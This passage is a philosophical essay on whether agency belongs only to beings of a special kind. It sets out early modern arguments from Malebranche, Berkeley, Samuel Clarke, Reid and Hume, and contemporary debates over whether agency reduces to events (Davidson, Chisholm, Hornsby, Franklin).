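# Is agency restricted to beings of a special kind, and what would ground the restriction?

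## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely undergo change or pass it on. When someone pushes a door open, the person acts and the door is only moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the earliest known use of "agent" in English to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where the word meant a force that can act on matter. Twentieth-century philosophers mostly wrote about "action", by which they meant what people do on purpose. "Agency" became common later. A search of journal titles reported in the same notes found 75 entries for the word between 1960 and 1989 and 597 between 1990 and 2014. Biologists now apply the term to organisms without a nervous system, and computer scientists apply it to programs.

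The restriction claim is that agency is a basic feature of the world and that only beings of one kind have it. Its defenders disagree about which kind. Some say that only God has agency, while others restrict it to minds, rational beings, animals or living things.

### Three claims in one

The restriction claim has three parts. The first is that agency is basic, meaning that an agent's acting does not consist in something else, such as events in nerves and muscles. The second is that agency is confined, meaning that nothing outside a certain class has it. The third specifies the class, for example as rational beings.

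Donald Davidson, whose work shaped the modern philosophy of action, counted only a narrow class of beings as agents but denied that agency is basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, he thought that only human beings have the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires, because having them takes a language. He explained action as mental events causing bodily movements in the right way. John Hyman's view is nearly the reverse. According to Randolph Clarke's *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, Hyman holds that causation by agents is as fundamental as causation by events, but that an agent is any substance that can cause change, such as a human being, a wasp or some soap.

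The third part needs more care, because "only rational beings are agents" includes confinement but its positive half, that rational beings are agents, does not. Some biologists attribute goal-directed, self-determining activity to every organism, with or without a nervous system. This view counts every organism as an agent but leaves open whether anything else is one. Many of these biologists also claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain such activity. *Biological agency*, a critique of their programme, argues that this further claim is theoretically unsound. One could accept that criticism and still call every organism an agent. One could also accept the first two parts and be undecided about the third, like a person who is sure that she acts and that stones do not, but does not know whether spiders do.

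Evidence against one part of the claim may therefore leave the other parts unaffected. For example, a proof that bacteria act would refute the restriction of agency to animals, but it wouldn't show that the claim is wrong about what agency consists in.

### Causes, reductions and grounds

In event causation, one event brings about another, as when a flash of lightning starts a brush fire. In substance causation, the cause is a persisting thing rather than an event involving it. Clarke's example is water dissolving sugar. He uses "substance" loosely, for anything that has properties, is not itself a property of something else, and lasts through change. A cup of water qualifies, although philosophers who use the word more strictly would call it a mere heap of molecules.

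Agent causation is substance causation in which the cause is an agent acting, such as a person raising an arm. An agent can also cause something without acting. If someone shoves a man into a shelf and the shelf falls, the man has caused the fall but has not exercised any capacity to act, so this is not agent causation.

Hardly anyone denies that water dissolves sugar. Philosophers disagree about what its doing so consists in, and here the idea of reduction comes in. To reduce one thing to others is to show that it consists in nothing more than them. The usual proposal for substances, simplified, is this:

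*A substance s causes an effect if and only if some event involving s causes that effect.*

On the proposal, a wrecking ball knocks down a wall just when some event involving the ball, such as its swinging into the bricks, causes the collapse. Clarke points out that this equivalence alone does not reduce one thing in the world to another. The reductionist must add that the ball's causing the collapse consists in the swing's causing it. E. J. Lowe, a metaphysician who thought that substances do all the causing, proposed the reverse equivalence, on which one event causes another only because some substance, by acting in a certain manner, makes a substance change. So a correct paraphrase leaves open whether causation by substances consists in causation by events or the other way around.

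A weaker position than reduction by definition is that each case of acting is fully made up of events, even if no formula covers every case. For example, one payment consists in handing over coins and another in a bank transfer. No list of physical conditions captures all payments, but we don't infer that a payment is something in addition to the coins or the transfer. Philosophers call this relation realization.

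Because of that possibility, basic concepts and basic things need separate treatment. A concept is basic if we cannot define it in simpler terms, and a thing is basic if it is not made up of anything else. Reid (2004), *Active Power in General*, a modernised text of an essay that the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published in 1788, makes the conceptual claim. Reid argues that power is too simple to define, as are magnitude, thought, duration, number and motion, all of which we understand perfectly well. Even if he was right, each exercise of power might consist entirely of events. Conversely, physicists can define an electron by its mass, charge and spin, although as far as they know it is not made up of anything else. A philosopher who shows that "action" cannot be defined in simpler terms has therefore shown that the concept is basic, but needs a further argument to show that actions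 themselves are.

The ground of a fact is what makes it the case, as distinct from what earlier caused it. The way a vase's molecules hold together is the ground of its fragility, while the glassblower who made the vase is a cause. A brute fact has no ground and no other explanation. If nothing explains why electrons carry the charge they do, it is a brute fact that they carry it.

### How much acting takes

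The main positions differ over which of these six cases involve agency. A person raises an arm. A spider crosses a floor. A bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar. Acid dissolves a piece of metal. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room cools below a set temperature. A software agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, books a flight.

People disagree about these cases partly because "agent" has several meanings. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, distinguishes four concepts of an agent.

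In the minimal sense, agency is doing something, as opposed to having something happen to one. Fred Dretske illustrated the contrast with a captive rat. The rat does something when it moves its paw towards a lever to get food, but something happens to it when a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it. Dretske proposed that the difference is whether the immediate cause of the movement lies inside the animal or outside it. By this test the person, the spider and the bacterium are all agents, and so are a beating heart and a thermostat. A species is not an agent, because extinction happens to it. The acid is hard to classify, because the reaction belongs to the metal as much as to the acid.

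The second concept comes from artificial intelligence, where an intelligent agent is anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) recounts that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a standard AI textbook, rank five kinds of agent by sophistication. A thermostat is a stock example of the simplest kind. More advanced kinds show goal-directedness, a tendency to reach or keep a certain state by varied means and despite disturbance. Virtually every organism is an intelligent agent in this sense, but so are many cells within organisms, so the concept does not distinguish whole organisms from their parts.

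Economists have a third concept, the rational agent, whose choices maximise its utility. The concept describes a pattern of choice, not what goes on in the chooser's head. An animal behaves as if it were maximising something when its choices are consistent. For example, if it prefers one food to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. Researchers have looked for such consistency in rats, pigeons and insects.

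The intentional concept is the most demanding. It requires that an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in a suitable way. A person who raises an arm in order to vote is the obvious example. The bacterium does not qualify, because we can explain its swimming without crediting it with a belief about where the sugar is. People disagree about the spider.

Some writers use "agent" more broadly than any of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, things act on each other in a very broad sense whenever they enter into causal relationships, as the acid does with the metal, and agency in this sense is "virtually everywhere". The biologist Michael Levin has argued that even memories can count as agents.

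Okasha also cautions, in Quanta Magazine (2026), that organisms that really are agents differ from those that merely act as if they were. Someone may find it useful to describe a spider as trying to maximise its offspring while remaining neutral on whether the spider tries to do anything. In the same article, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell objects to all-or-none definitions of agency. If he is right, the restriction claim needs restating, but it does not obviously fail, because a capacity can come in degrees and still be wholly absent from stones.

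Many authors rely only on intuition about the thermostat. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reports that most people would not want to call it a true agent, and gives the reason that it merely reacts and has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. That reason matters more than the intuition, which probably depends on which of the four concepts people have in mind.

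"Agent" is also a legal term, which complicates the case of the software agent. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to anything. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) avoids the word "agency" for artificial systems and uses "agenticness" for the degree to which they have agent-like attributes. So calling the flight-booking program an agent tells us little about whether it acts.

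### Responsibility and consciousness

Acting differs from deserving blame for acting. Reid observed that we do not blame the lower animals, because they seem to follow whatever impulse is strongest at the moment. To conclude from this that animals do not act, we must also assume that acting requires everything that deserving blame requires. A dog that digs up a flower bed seems to have done something, but few people think it deserves blame in the way its owner might. Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, draws the same distinction for human beings. He argues that we should not believe that anyone deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, but he does not deny that people act.

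Consciousness is also at least partly separable from agency. Davidson described a cook who adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste without consciously reasoning about it, yet still acts. Reid described the converse case of a man who is struck with paralysis in his sleep, wakes up fully conscious, and does not know that he has lost the power of speech until he tries to talk. Neither example shows that a being with no consciousness at all could act, since the cook is conscious throughout, so it remains an open question whether the bacterium can.

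### The proposed classes

Each candidate class has had at least one defender. Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century French priest and philosopher, held that God is the only true cause, so when I will my arm to rise, God moves it. George Berkeley thought that only minds are active, and that human minds can move their own limbs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* lists him with Thomas Reid as an early believer in agent causation. Reid restricted agency further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he required both a will and enough understanding to direct it, and he attributed the spider's web to mere instinct.

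The British philosopher Helen Steward extends agency to sufficiently complex animals. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who work on the theory of living systems, extend it to bacteria but not to existing machines, because they hold that an agent must maintain itself through its own metabolism. Hyman does not restrict agency to a special class of beings.

Not all of these authors considered all six cases. Where they did not, the table applies their criterion.

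| Class | Defender | Person | Spider | Bacterium | Acid | Thermostat | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| God | Malebranche | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Minds | Berkeley | Yes | If it has a mind | If it has a mind | No | No | If it has a mind |
| Rational beings | Reid | Yes | No | No | No | No | Not without will and understanding |
| Animals | Steward | Yes | If complex enough | No | No | No | No |
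| Living things | Barandiaran and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No special class | Hyman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The computer running it, yes |

The table records which beings each defender counts as agents, but not whether agency is basic. Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, explain agency through self-maintenance and the regulation of an organism's exchanges with its surroundings. An explanation of that sort could succeed even if there is no irreducible power to act.

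### What could ground the restriction

Suppose that one of the first five rows is right. Why does that class have agency when everything else lacks it?

One answer grounds the restriction in a further feature that members of the class share. For Reid, this would be will and understanding, which he thought a being needs to have a two-way power, a power to do something or to refrain in the same circumstances. For theorists of living systems, it would be organisational closure, an arrangement in which the parts of a system produce and maintain one another. Someone who gives this answer can still claim that agency is basic, because agency might be an emergent power that appears when a being has the feature. An emergent power is one that a whole has when its parts are suitably arranged and that is not the sum of the parts' powers.

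Another answer is that nothing grounds the restriction, and it is a brute fact that these beings can act and others cannot. This is consistent, but Clarke argues that if all other causation is fundamentally causation by events, there is a strong presumption that the same holds for agents. Anyone who makes an exception of agents has to overcome that presumption.

The remaining answer is that agency is not restricted to beings of a special kind, so there is no restriction to ground. Hyman does not need to explain why soap lacks agency, because on his view soap has it. A critic might also suspect that the dispute is verbal, meaning that it would disappear if the parties stopped using the contested word and said what they meant. Perhaps Reid and Hyman agree about everything soap does and differ only over whether to call it acting.

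## The argument that only beings with a will can act

Reid was making more than a verbal point when he withheld agency from inanimate things such as soap. He thought that they probably have no power to change anything, so that when soap seems to remove grease, something else removes it. Malebranche, Berkeley and the English theologian Samuel Clarke had argued for similar conclusions in the century or so before him. All four connected acting with willing, but they disagreed about why the two are connected and about whether a person who raises an arm really does anything.

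### Causes that cannot fail

Malebranche, in *The Search for Truth*, defines a true cause as one "such that the mind perceives a necessary connection between it and its effect". Human willing does not meet this standard, since someone can will their arm to rise and the arm can stay still. God's willing does, because it would be a contradiction for an all-powerful being to will something that did not happen. Malebranche concludes that God is the only true cause. Human willing is only an occasional cause, which prompts God to act according to general laws he has laid down.

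Fisher (2011), in *Causal and Logical Necessity in Malebranche's Occasionalism*, calls this the "no necessary connection" argument. Malebranche supports it with an argument from ignorance. Moving an arm requires sending animal spirits, a fine fluid that physiologists of his day believed ran through the nerves, to the right muscles. Yet people who have never heard of nerves move their arms all the time, often more skilfully than anatomists. Even a man too weak to overturn a tower knows what overturning it would take, he argues, but nobody knows what it takes to move a finger. He concludes that we only will the movement, and that God, who knows how to produce it, does so.

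This second argument needs the premise that nothing can bring about a change without knowing how. Someone who thinks that fire melts wax will reject that premise, since fire knows nothing. So the argument can persuade only people who already believe that causing things requires a mind.

Malebranche thinks God could not have lent any of his power to others. Suppose God has decided that a certain body will move whenever an angel wills it to. Given that decision, the body has to move, so God's will moves it and the angel's willing is only the occasion. God could also punish a demon by moving bodies to the right whenever the demon willed them to the left. The demon's willing would still regularly precede a movement, but we would hardly say the demon had the power to move things.

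For Malebranche, then, God's omnipotence grounds the restriction. Having a will is not enough, and a human will has no more real power over an arm than a stone has. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolas Malebranche* reports that he calls the will active "in a sense", because the mind can direct its general inclination towards the good at one object or another.

The argument depends almost entirely on defining a cause as something that guarantees its effect. If a cause only has to bring about its effect, the fact that willing sometimes fails doesn't show that it isn't a cause when it succeeds. A necessary connection can also result from how we describe something. A fatal wound necessarily kills, because otherwise we would not call it fatal, and an omnipotent being's will may necessarily succeed for the same reason. Malebranche can answer that God is omnipotent by nature,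 while a wound is fatal only because of how things turned out. That seems a fair answer, but it requires an opponent to accept that such a God exists.

### Inert ideas and active spirits

Berkeley thinks human beings can act, at least a little, but he argues in *Principles* (1710) that ideas cannot. By "ideas" he means everything we perceive, including colours, sounds and tables. He reasons that ideas exist only in minds, so they contain only what we perceive in them. When we attend to an idea, we perceive no power or activity in it. He concludes that ideas contain none, and that no idea can alter another.

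Yet ideas keep appearing, changing and vanishing, and something must cause this. It cannot be an idea, so it must be a substance. Berkeley believes he has already shown that there are no material substances, which leaves only an immaterial one, a spirit. We also know from our own case what a spirit's activity is like, since I can call up or dismiss a mental image just by willing it. When we talk of unthinking agents, or of producing ideas without willing, he says, "we only amuse ourselves with words". But what I see when I open my eyes in daylight does not depend on my will, and Berkeley infers that it depends on the will of another, more powerful spirit.

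Berkeley grounds the restriction in the nature of spirit. He holds that only spirits and ideas exist, and that spirits are active while ideas are passive. Every spirit can therefore act, although human spirits can do little. Berkeley writes that my will can affect other people only by moving my own limbs, and that whether the movement produces an idea in someone else's mind depends on God. If I wave to a friend, I move my arm, but God makes my friend see it.

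The first step works only for someone who shares Berkeley's view that things are nothing more than what we perceive. Someone who believes in matter can agree that a tomato's redness and roundness look inert but hold that the tomato also has powers we can't see in it.

Berkeley's account of spirits raises another difficulty. He says that we cannot perceive a spirit and know it only by its effects. But if effects are enough reason to credit an unperceived spirit with power, why aren't they enough reason to credit an unperceived body with it? Berkeley replies that philosophers use "matter" to mean an inert, senseless substance, and that the notion is contradictory anyway. The first point holds only against philosophers who define matter as inert. The second depends on his wider case against matter, which few philosophers now accept.

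### Whether an agent can be passive

Samuel Clarke based his argument on the concept of an agent. His opponent Anthony Collins, a freethinker with materialist leanings, had published a book arguing that human actions are never free. In his remarks on that book, Clarke (1717) replied that his letters to Leibniz had already dealt with most of Collins's arguments.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke* (2003), Clarke told Leibniz that if reasons determined what a free agent did, the agent would be merely passive. But a "passive agent" is a contradiction, because the concept of agency includes activity. A "necessary agent" is a contradiction for the same reason. The editor's glossary to *A Demonstration of the Being and Attributes of God* explains that Clarke used this phrase for something that does whatever causes compel it to do and has no freedom to intervene.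 In the *Demonstration*, Clarke says that a real agent has "a power of beginning motion".

This argument rests on the principle that what is passive cannot cause anything active. Samuel Clarke held that judging is passive. When I look out of the window and judge that it is raining, I don't decide to think so. On his view, then, my judgment that I ought to take an umbrella cannot cause my choice to take one, and the will has to do that itself. His opponents said that a person's last judgment before acting makes the choice necessary. In a passage that Information Philosopher quotes, Clarke allows only a "necessity upon supposition", meaning that if we suppose a man wills something, it follows that he wills it, just as anything that exists must exist while it exists.

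He considered matter passive. He took Newton's physics to show that gravity is not inherent in matter and that the laws of nature describe how God's power operates. Unlike Malebranche, he thought that human souls also move things.

The American theologian Jonathan Edwards objected in 1754 that this leads to an infinite regress, because if only something active can cause a choice, each choice must come from an earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Samuel Clarke's behalf that the will causes each choice directly. Leibniz's objection is harder to meet. The will can either follow a judgment or not in exactly the same circumstances, so nothing explains why it does one rather than the other. Clarke's best response was that any other account would make agents passive.

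Samuel Clarke's response relies heavily on his definition of an agent, but defining what an agent would have to be does not establish that any exist. Collins could accept the definition and conclude that human beings are not agents in Clarke's sense, although they still do things because they want to.

The definition also doesn't mention a will. As far as physicists know, nothing makes a uranium nucleus decay at the particular moment it does. The nucleus seems to begin a motion, though it has no will. To exclude it, Samuel Clarke would have to add that God is responsible for whatever matter seems to do by itself, and the concept of an agent gives him no reason to say that.

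### Power known from exertion

Reid could not argue from a definition, since he thought power indefinable. He asked where we get the idea of it. Locke had held that watching bodies gives us only an obscure idea of active power, and that the clear one comes from finding that we can start and stop our own movements and thoughts. Reid turned this into an argument about who can act:

1. We never observe active power at work outside ourselves. We see a plant grow, but we see neither what makes it grow nor how.
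2. In our own voluntary actions we are conscious of exerting ourselves, and our only conception of active power comes from this.
3. We exert power only by willing. Our hearts beat and we digest our food, but we do not regard these as our own doing, because they are not subject to our will.
4. Willing takes some understanding, since one must have a conception of what one wills.
5. So the only active power that we can distinctly conceive belongs to beings with will and understanding.
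6. Nothing that we observe gives us good grounds for attributing active power to inanimate things.
7. It is therefore most probable that only beings with some will and understanding have it.

Maria Alvarez (2010) notes in her essay *Thomas Reid* that Reid also held that every active power is a two-way power. Something has to settle whether such a power is used, and Reid could think of nothing but a will that could settle it.

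Reid believes in the restriction mainly because of the limits of what we can conceive. Those limits can hardly ground the restriction, since they would explain why we believe that soap is passive, not what makes it passive. He comes closest to giving a ground with this point about power and refraining: soap has no will, so nothing in it could settle whether it acts.

Reid argues that even a complete physics would not identify the real cause of anything, although scientists seemed to treat gravity and magnetism as powers of matter. He compares three people who watch a magnet turn a compass needle. A sailor says that the magnet moves the needle, a follower of Descartes says that a stream of invisible particles does, and a follower of Newton admits that he doesn't know the cause and looks for the law that governs the needle's motion. Reid sides with the Newtonian. He holds that a law is only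 the rule by which some cause works, and that it no more moves the needle than the rules of navigation steer a ship.

He also has an explanation for why we say that the wind blows and the sea rages. Early peoples thought that such things were alive, and people kept using the active verbs after the belief had gone, much as we still say that the sun rises.

### What we perceive when we move an arm

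David Hume had attacked the appeal to our own exertion decades earlier. *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, the seventh section of his first *Enquiry*, starts from the principle that every idea copies an impression, something we have felt through the senses or inwardly. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the second ball move after the first, but nothing that ties the two movements together. Hume then asks whether we get an idea of power from feeling our own will at work, and gives three reasons why we do not.

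First, we do not perceive how the will moves the body. If we were conscious of a power in the will, we would know how it is connected with its effect, and so how mind and body are united. But that union is as mysterious to us as the ability to move mountains by wishing would be.

Hume also argues that we learn the limits of the will only by experience. We can move our tongues and fingers at will but not our hearts or livers. If we felt a power in the first case and not in the second, we could tell without trying why the will moves some organs and not others. Hume adds the case of a man whose leg has just become paralysed. When he tries to move it, he feels as able to as a healthy man does. But he lacks the power to move it, and consciousness, Hume holds, is never mistaken, so Hume concludes that neither man is conscious of any power.

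Finally, anatomists tell us that the will first moves muscles, nerves and animal spirits, and perhaps something smaller still, rather than the limb itself. We will the arm to rise, but a different event happens first, one we know nothing about, and others follow until the arm goes up. It is hard to see how we could be conscious of a power when we don't know its immediate effect.

Hume extends the argument to Berkeley's favourite case, calling up ideas at will. We find that an idea comes when we want it, but we don't find how the wanting produces it. We also have more control over our thoughts in the morning than in the evening, and before a heavy meal than after it, and we learn this only from experience.

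Malebranche had used the same facts about nerves to argue that God moves our arms. Hume thought this argument took philosophers into "fairy land", far beyond anything we could check. He also objected that we understand how God's mind acts on bodies no better than how bodies act on one another, so if our ignorance is a reason to deny power to bodies, it is equally a reason to deny it to God.

In giving these three reasons, Hume assumes that to be conscious of a power is to know how it works, which is a demanding standard. Someone who turns on a lamp knows that she is doing so, even if she knows nothing about the wiring. She also has the power to turn it on, although her finger touches only the switch. So the facts about nerves do not show that we cannot move our arms, or even that we are unaware of moving them. The paralysed man is better evidence for Hume. His experience of trying seems to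 be just like a healthy person's, so the experience of trying cannot by itself reveal that a power is present.

Reid agreed, and used a similar case of paralysis. He held that we are conscious of exerting ourselves but only infer the power. He disputed Hume's principle that all ideas copy impressions. Hume had supported it with examples, which cannot rule out exceptions. Reid thought there are many exceptions, because we get ideas such as "premise" and "probability" from reasoning, not from the senses. He also pointed out that we presuppose power whenever we deliberate, give advice or make a promise. For example, a man who promises to pay tomorrow is dishonest if he does not believe he will be able to.

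These replies show that we have an idea of power and cannot easily do without it, but they do not show that we have the power, and Reid admitted that such a belief can be false. He also granted that, for all we know, willing is only the occasion for something else to move our nerves, as Malebranche thought. He considered this harmless because a man who deliberately shoots his neighbour is guilty of murder, although he supplied neither the spark nor the force of the powder.

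Alvarez thinks Reid's conclusion is self-defeating, because he set out to explain our power to change things in the world and ends up saying that we may have no such power. She also doubts that he can escape a regress like the one Edwards alleged. Reid says that we cause our volitions (acts of will) by exerting power, and that exerting power takes an act of will, so each volition seems to need another before it. Alvarez proposes giving up both volitions and the view that matter is inert, and saying that people move their bodies directly, at will. Much of modern agent causation starts from that idea.

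### From what we can conceive to what there is

If Reid is right about the origin of our idea of active power, and we cannot conceive of such a power without a will, does it follow that no active power exists without one?

One of Reid's own examples suggests that the limits of our conception of a power don't show which things have it. He says that if all human beings had been blind, we would have had no conception of the power of seeing. But hawks would still have seen, so a blind humanity that reasoned as Reid does would have been wrong to conclude that probably nothing sees. Reid also says that human beings cannot know whether the causes at work in nature think, which fits badly with the claim that inanimate things are probably passive.

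Reid's best answer is about meaning, and it does not claim that what we cannot conceive cannot exist. If someone tells him that a thing without thought or will can be an efficient cause (a cause that really produces its effect), he replies that he does not understand them, just as he would not understand someone who said that a lifeless thing was in pain. We know what pain is from having it, and the word means nothing when applied to something without life or feeling. Similarly, if we learned what acting is from our own voluntary exertion, then anyone who says that acid acts on metal has to explain what they are attributing to the acid. It is not enough to say that a change in the metal regularly follows, because Reid never denied that.

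This demand is reasonable, but Reid's own account can meet it. He distinguishes a direct conception of a thing, as it is in itself, from a relative conception of it, through its relations to other things. A librarian who has only a shelf number can pick out the right book without knowing its author or subject. Relative conceptions can also be more exact than direct ones. For example, we cannot picture a thousand-sided figure distinctly, but we can prove things about it. Reid says that we conceive of all power in this relative way, including a magnet's power to attract iron. So we can conceive of the acid's power as whatever it is about the acid that makes the metal dissolve. We don't learn from this what the power is in itself, but on Reid's account we don't know that about our own power either.

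Reid would say that an acid's ability to dissolve metal is not power in the strict sense, because acid in contact with the right metal cannot refrain from dissolving it. The acid does therefore lack a two-way power, but it follows that it lacks all power only if every power is two-way, which is one of the things in dispute.

Meixner defends a related contemporary argument in *Agent-Causation*. He says that however closely we examine an event, we find no causal power in it, only one event after another. He also holds that every event must have a sufficient cause, so causes must be something other than events. He concludes that they are agents, which select one of several possible events and make it actual. Selecting requires awareness of alternatives, he argues, so every cause is a conscious being or a group of them. Since human beings and animals cannot account for everything that happens,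 he accepts that there are probably also conscious beings without bodies.

Meixner acknowledges that the same scrutiny seems to reveal no causal power in anything. He uses it against events and facts but not against agents, because he holds that something must be a cause. But this reason only supports the conclusion that some things have causal power, and the acid, which is neither an event nor a fact, might be one of them. Meixner excludes the acid by making selection part of his definition of causing, as Samuel Clarke had made activity part of the definition of an agent.

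The early modern case now supports only a conditional claim. If to act is to exercise a power that one could have left unused, then something in the agent has to settle whether to use it, and a will is the only thing we know from our own experience that seems to do this. That gives some reason to deny that acid and thermostats act in this demanding sense, but no reason to think that they are inert, or that whatever settles the matter in us is more than a series of events in the brain.

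## The argument that an agent's acting is not reducible to events

Many philosophers think that a person's acting is nothing more than a series of mental events. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, calls this the orthodoxy in the philosophy of mind, although she rejects it. The standard theory, which grew out of Davidson's work in the 1960s, is that an event is an action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Davidson thought that to have an intention is just to have a suitable desire and belief. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action now treat intentions as separate states that start and guide what we do.

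### Raising an arm and losing one's grip

Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote for a motion. She wants the motion to pass, and she believes that raising her arm will count as a vote for it. The desire and belief lead her to form an intention to raise her arm now, the intention sets off signals to her muscles, and the arm goes up. The desire and belief cause the movement, and they are also her reason for making it. If her neighbour had grabbed her wrist and lifted it, her arm might have followed the same path, but her mental states would not have caused the movement, and she would not have acted.

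The theory would be false without the words "in the right way". Davidson illustrated the problem, which philosophers call deviant causation, with a climber who is holding another climber on a rope. In Wallace's retelling in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, the man is aware of the danger and wants to survive, and this frightens him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the very movement they give him a reason to make. But he never chose to let go, and we would not say that he dropped his companion intentionally.

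Requiring an intention doesn't help much in specifying the right way, because a man could decide to let go and be so appalled by his decision that his hands go weak before he can carry it out. We could say that the right way is whatever happens when the agent himself loosens his grip, but that uses the idea of an agent doing something, which the theory is supposed to explain. Critics suspect that no better answer exists. Even if they are right, it follows only that we cannot define acting in terms of events, and each case of acting could still consist of events.

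### How the agent disappears

The more serious complaint is that if the committee member's desire, belief and intention cause her arm to rise, the theory leaves nothing for her to do. A. I. Melden, an early critic, wrote in 1961 that a person in this position would be "a helpless victim of all that occurs in and to him". Philosophers now call this the disappearing agent objection. Roderick Chisholm, David Velleman and Jennifer Hornsby all give versions of it, but they disagree about what the theory leaves out.

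In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) argues that if a man is responsible for shooting someone, he must have been able not to shoot. He would not have been able to refrain if somebody had forced his finger onto the trigger, and Chisholm thinks the same is true if his own beliefs and desires caused him to shoot. He compares a weak-willed man overcome by desire to a badly built dam that has to break when a flood hits it. But if nothing caused the shot, nobody is responsible for it. Chisholm concludes that the man himself, rather than another event, must have caused some event in the shooting, presumably one in his brain. He calls this immanent causation, as opposed to transeunt causation, in which one event causes another.

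This sounds odd, because people who pick up a stick do nothing to their brains. Chisholm answers that we make many things happen without doing them in the ordinary sense. Someone who picks up a stick also moves air particles, perhaps without knowing it, and he makes the brain event happen in a similarly unwitting way.

Chisholm finds it harder to answer the objection that he must say how an agent's causing a brain event differs from the event's just happening. The agent does nothing else to bring the event about, or we would have to ask what caused that. So Chisholm can say only that the agent caused the event in one case and not in the other. He adds that we are no better able to say how one event's causing another differs from its merely coming first. But an earlier event can help explain the timing of a later one, as striking a match helps explain why the flame appeared when it did. The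 agent was there for years before the brain event and was still there afterwards, so citing him doesn't explain why it happened when it did. In 1995 Chisholm withdrew his claim and wrote that agent causation is a kind of event causation.

His argument also has a gap, because it treats desires as causes that, like the flood, leave no alternative. If the man's desires had only made the shot likely, they could have caused it while leaving him able to refrain.

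Velleman's complaint is narrower. He accepts that events can explain action, but thinks that beliefs and desires alone are not enough. In a passage that Franklin quotes in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, Then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist*, Velleman writes that the agent's role is "to intervene between reasons and intention". When a person acts in the full sense, her reasons influence her and she then forms the intention. The usual account goes directly from the reasons to the intention, so nothing in it plays her role. Velleman wants to find the mental event or state that plays it.

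Hornsby thinks adding mental states cannot help, because the mistake is to look for agency among events at all. One of her reasons is that people can do something intentionally without there being any event that is their doing it. For example, someone might decide against a chocolate and keep her hand still, or let the telephone ring because she doesn't want to talk. We explain these cases like any others, by what the person wanted and thought. If an actress spoils a show for revenge, the explanation is the same whether she drugged the leading man or stayed at home. So Hornsby thinks we should explain why the person did something, not why a movement occurred.

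She has shown that a theory about bodily movements leaves out part of agency. It would be strange if I were involved as an agent when I raise my arm but not when I let the phone ring. But this does not show that my part in raising my arm is anything more than events.

Hornsby also disagrees with philosophers such as Richard Taylor who hold that agents cause their actions. On her view, a driver who slams on the brakes causes the car to stop, but she does not cause her slamming on the brakes, which is her action. So we don't have to picture the agent as intervening in a chain of events that leads up to the action. Chisholm, by contrast, placed the agent at the start of such a chain. He was discussing only actions for which people are responsible, while Velleman was concerned with human action at its most deliberate and Hornsby with everything people do intentionally.

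### Resistance to reduction

Most defenders of agent causation have been libertarians, who think that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. They usually argue that chance alone cannot give a person more control. If only mental events cause her decision, she has no more control over it when those events leave it open than when they make it inevitable. They conclude that to be free, she must also have the power to cause the decision herself.

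Franklin replies that the agent could have this power even if determinism were true. Suppose Jones, who has just left school, is choosing between Yale and Harvard, and his motives give him a 0.7 probability of using his power to choose Yale. If motives can raise the probability to 0.7, it's hard to see why they could not raise it to 1. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor has objected that nothing can cause an agent's causing of a decision. A burning fuse causes dynamite to shatter rock by causing the first event in that process, the release of hot gas. But an agent's causing of a decision begins with an agent, not an event, and nothing can have a substance as its effect. Franklin answers that this rules out only causing it in the way the fuse does. Anyone who thinks causation by agents is basic should expect it to work differently.

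That reply seems right as far as it goes, although Franklin mostly relies on our being able to conceive of an agent whose motives determine how she uses her power, which is not strong evidence that there could be one. If he is right, libertarians need another reason to believe in agent causation. He thinks the real reason is the following, which he calls the It Ain't Me Argument:

1. An agent determines her own decision only if she weighs her motives against each other and causes the decision on that basis.
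2. If certain states and events do this weighing and causing, then she does it only if she is identical to some of them.
3. No agent is identical to a state, an event or a collection of them.
4. So if states and events do the weighing and causing, she does not determine her own decision.
5. So if she does determine it, she causes it herself, and states and events are not its only causes.

Suppose a thief is wondering whether to rob a church poor box. He needs the money, but he remembers promising his dying mother to live a good life. If his need simply overpowers the memory, he seems not to have decided anything.

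None of the five steps mentions determinism, so someone who thinks that free will and determinism are compatible can accept them all. Franklin concludes that if libertarians have reason to believe in agent causation, so does everyone else. He does not claim that libertarians do have reason to believe in it, or that all action requires it. He allows that the thief might act, though not freely, when mental events alone cause the action.

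A reductionist has to reject the second or the third premise. Some reject the third and say, roughly as Hume did, that a person is a bundle of mental states. They then have to explain which states a person could lose without ceasing to exist, which is hard. The second premise looks easier to attack.

### A desire that does the agent's work

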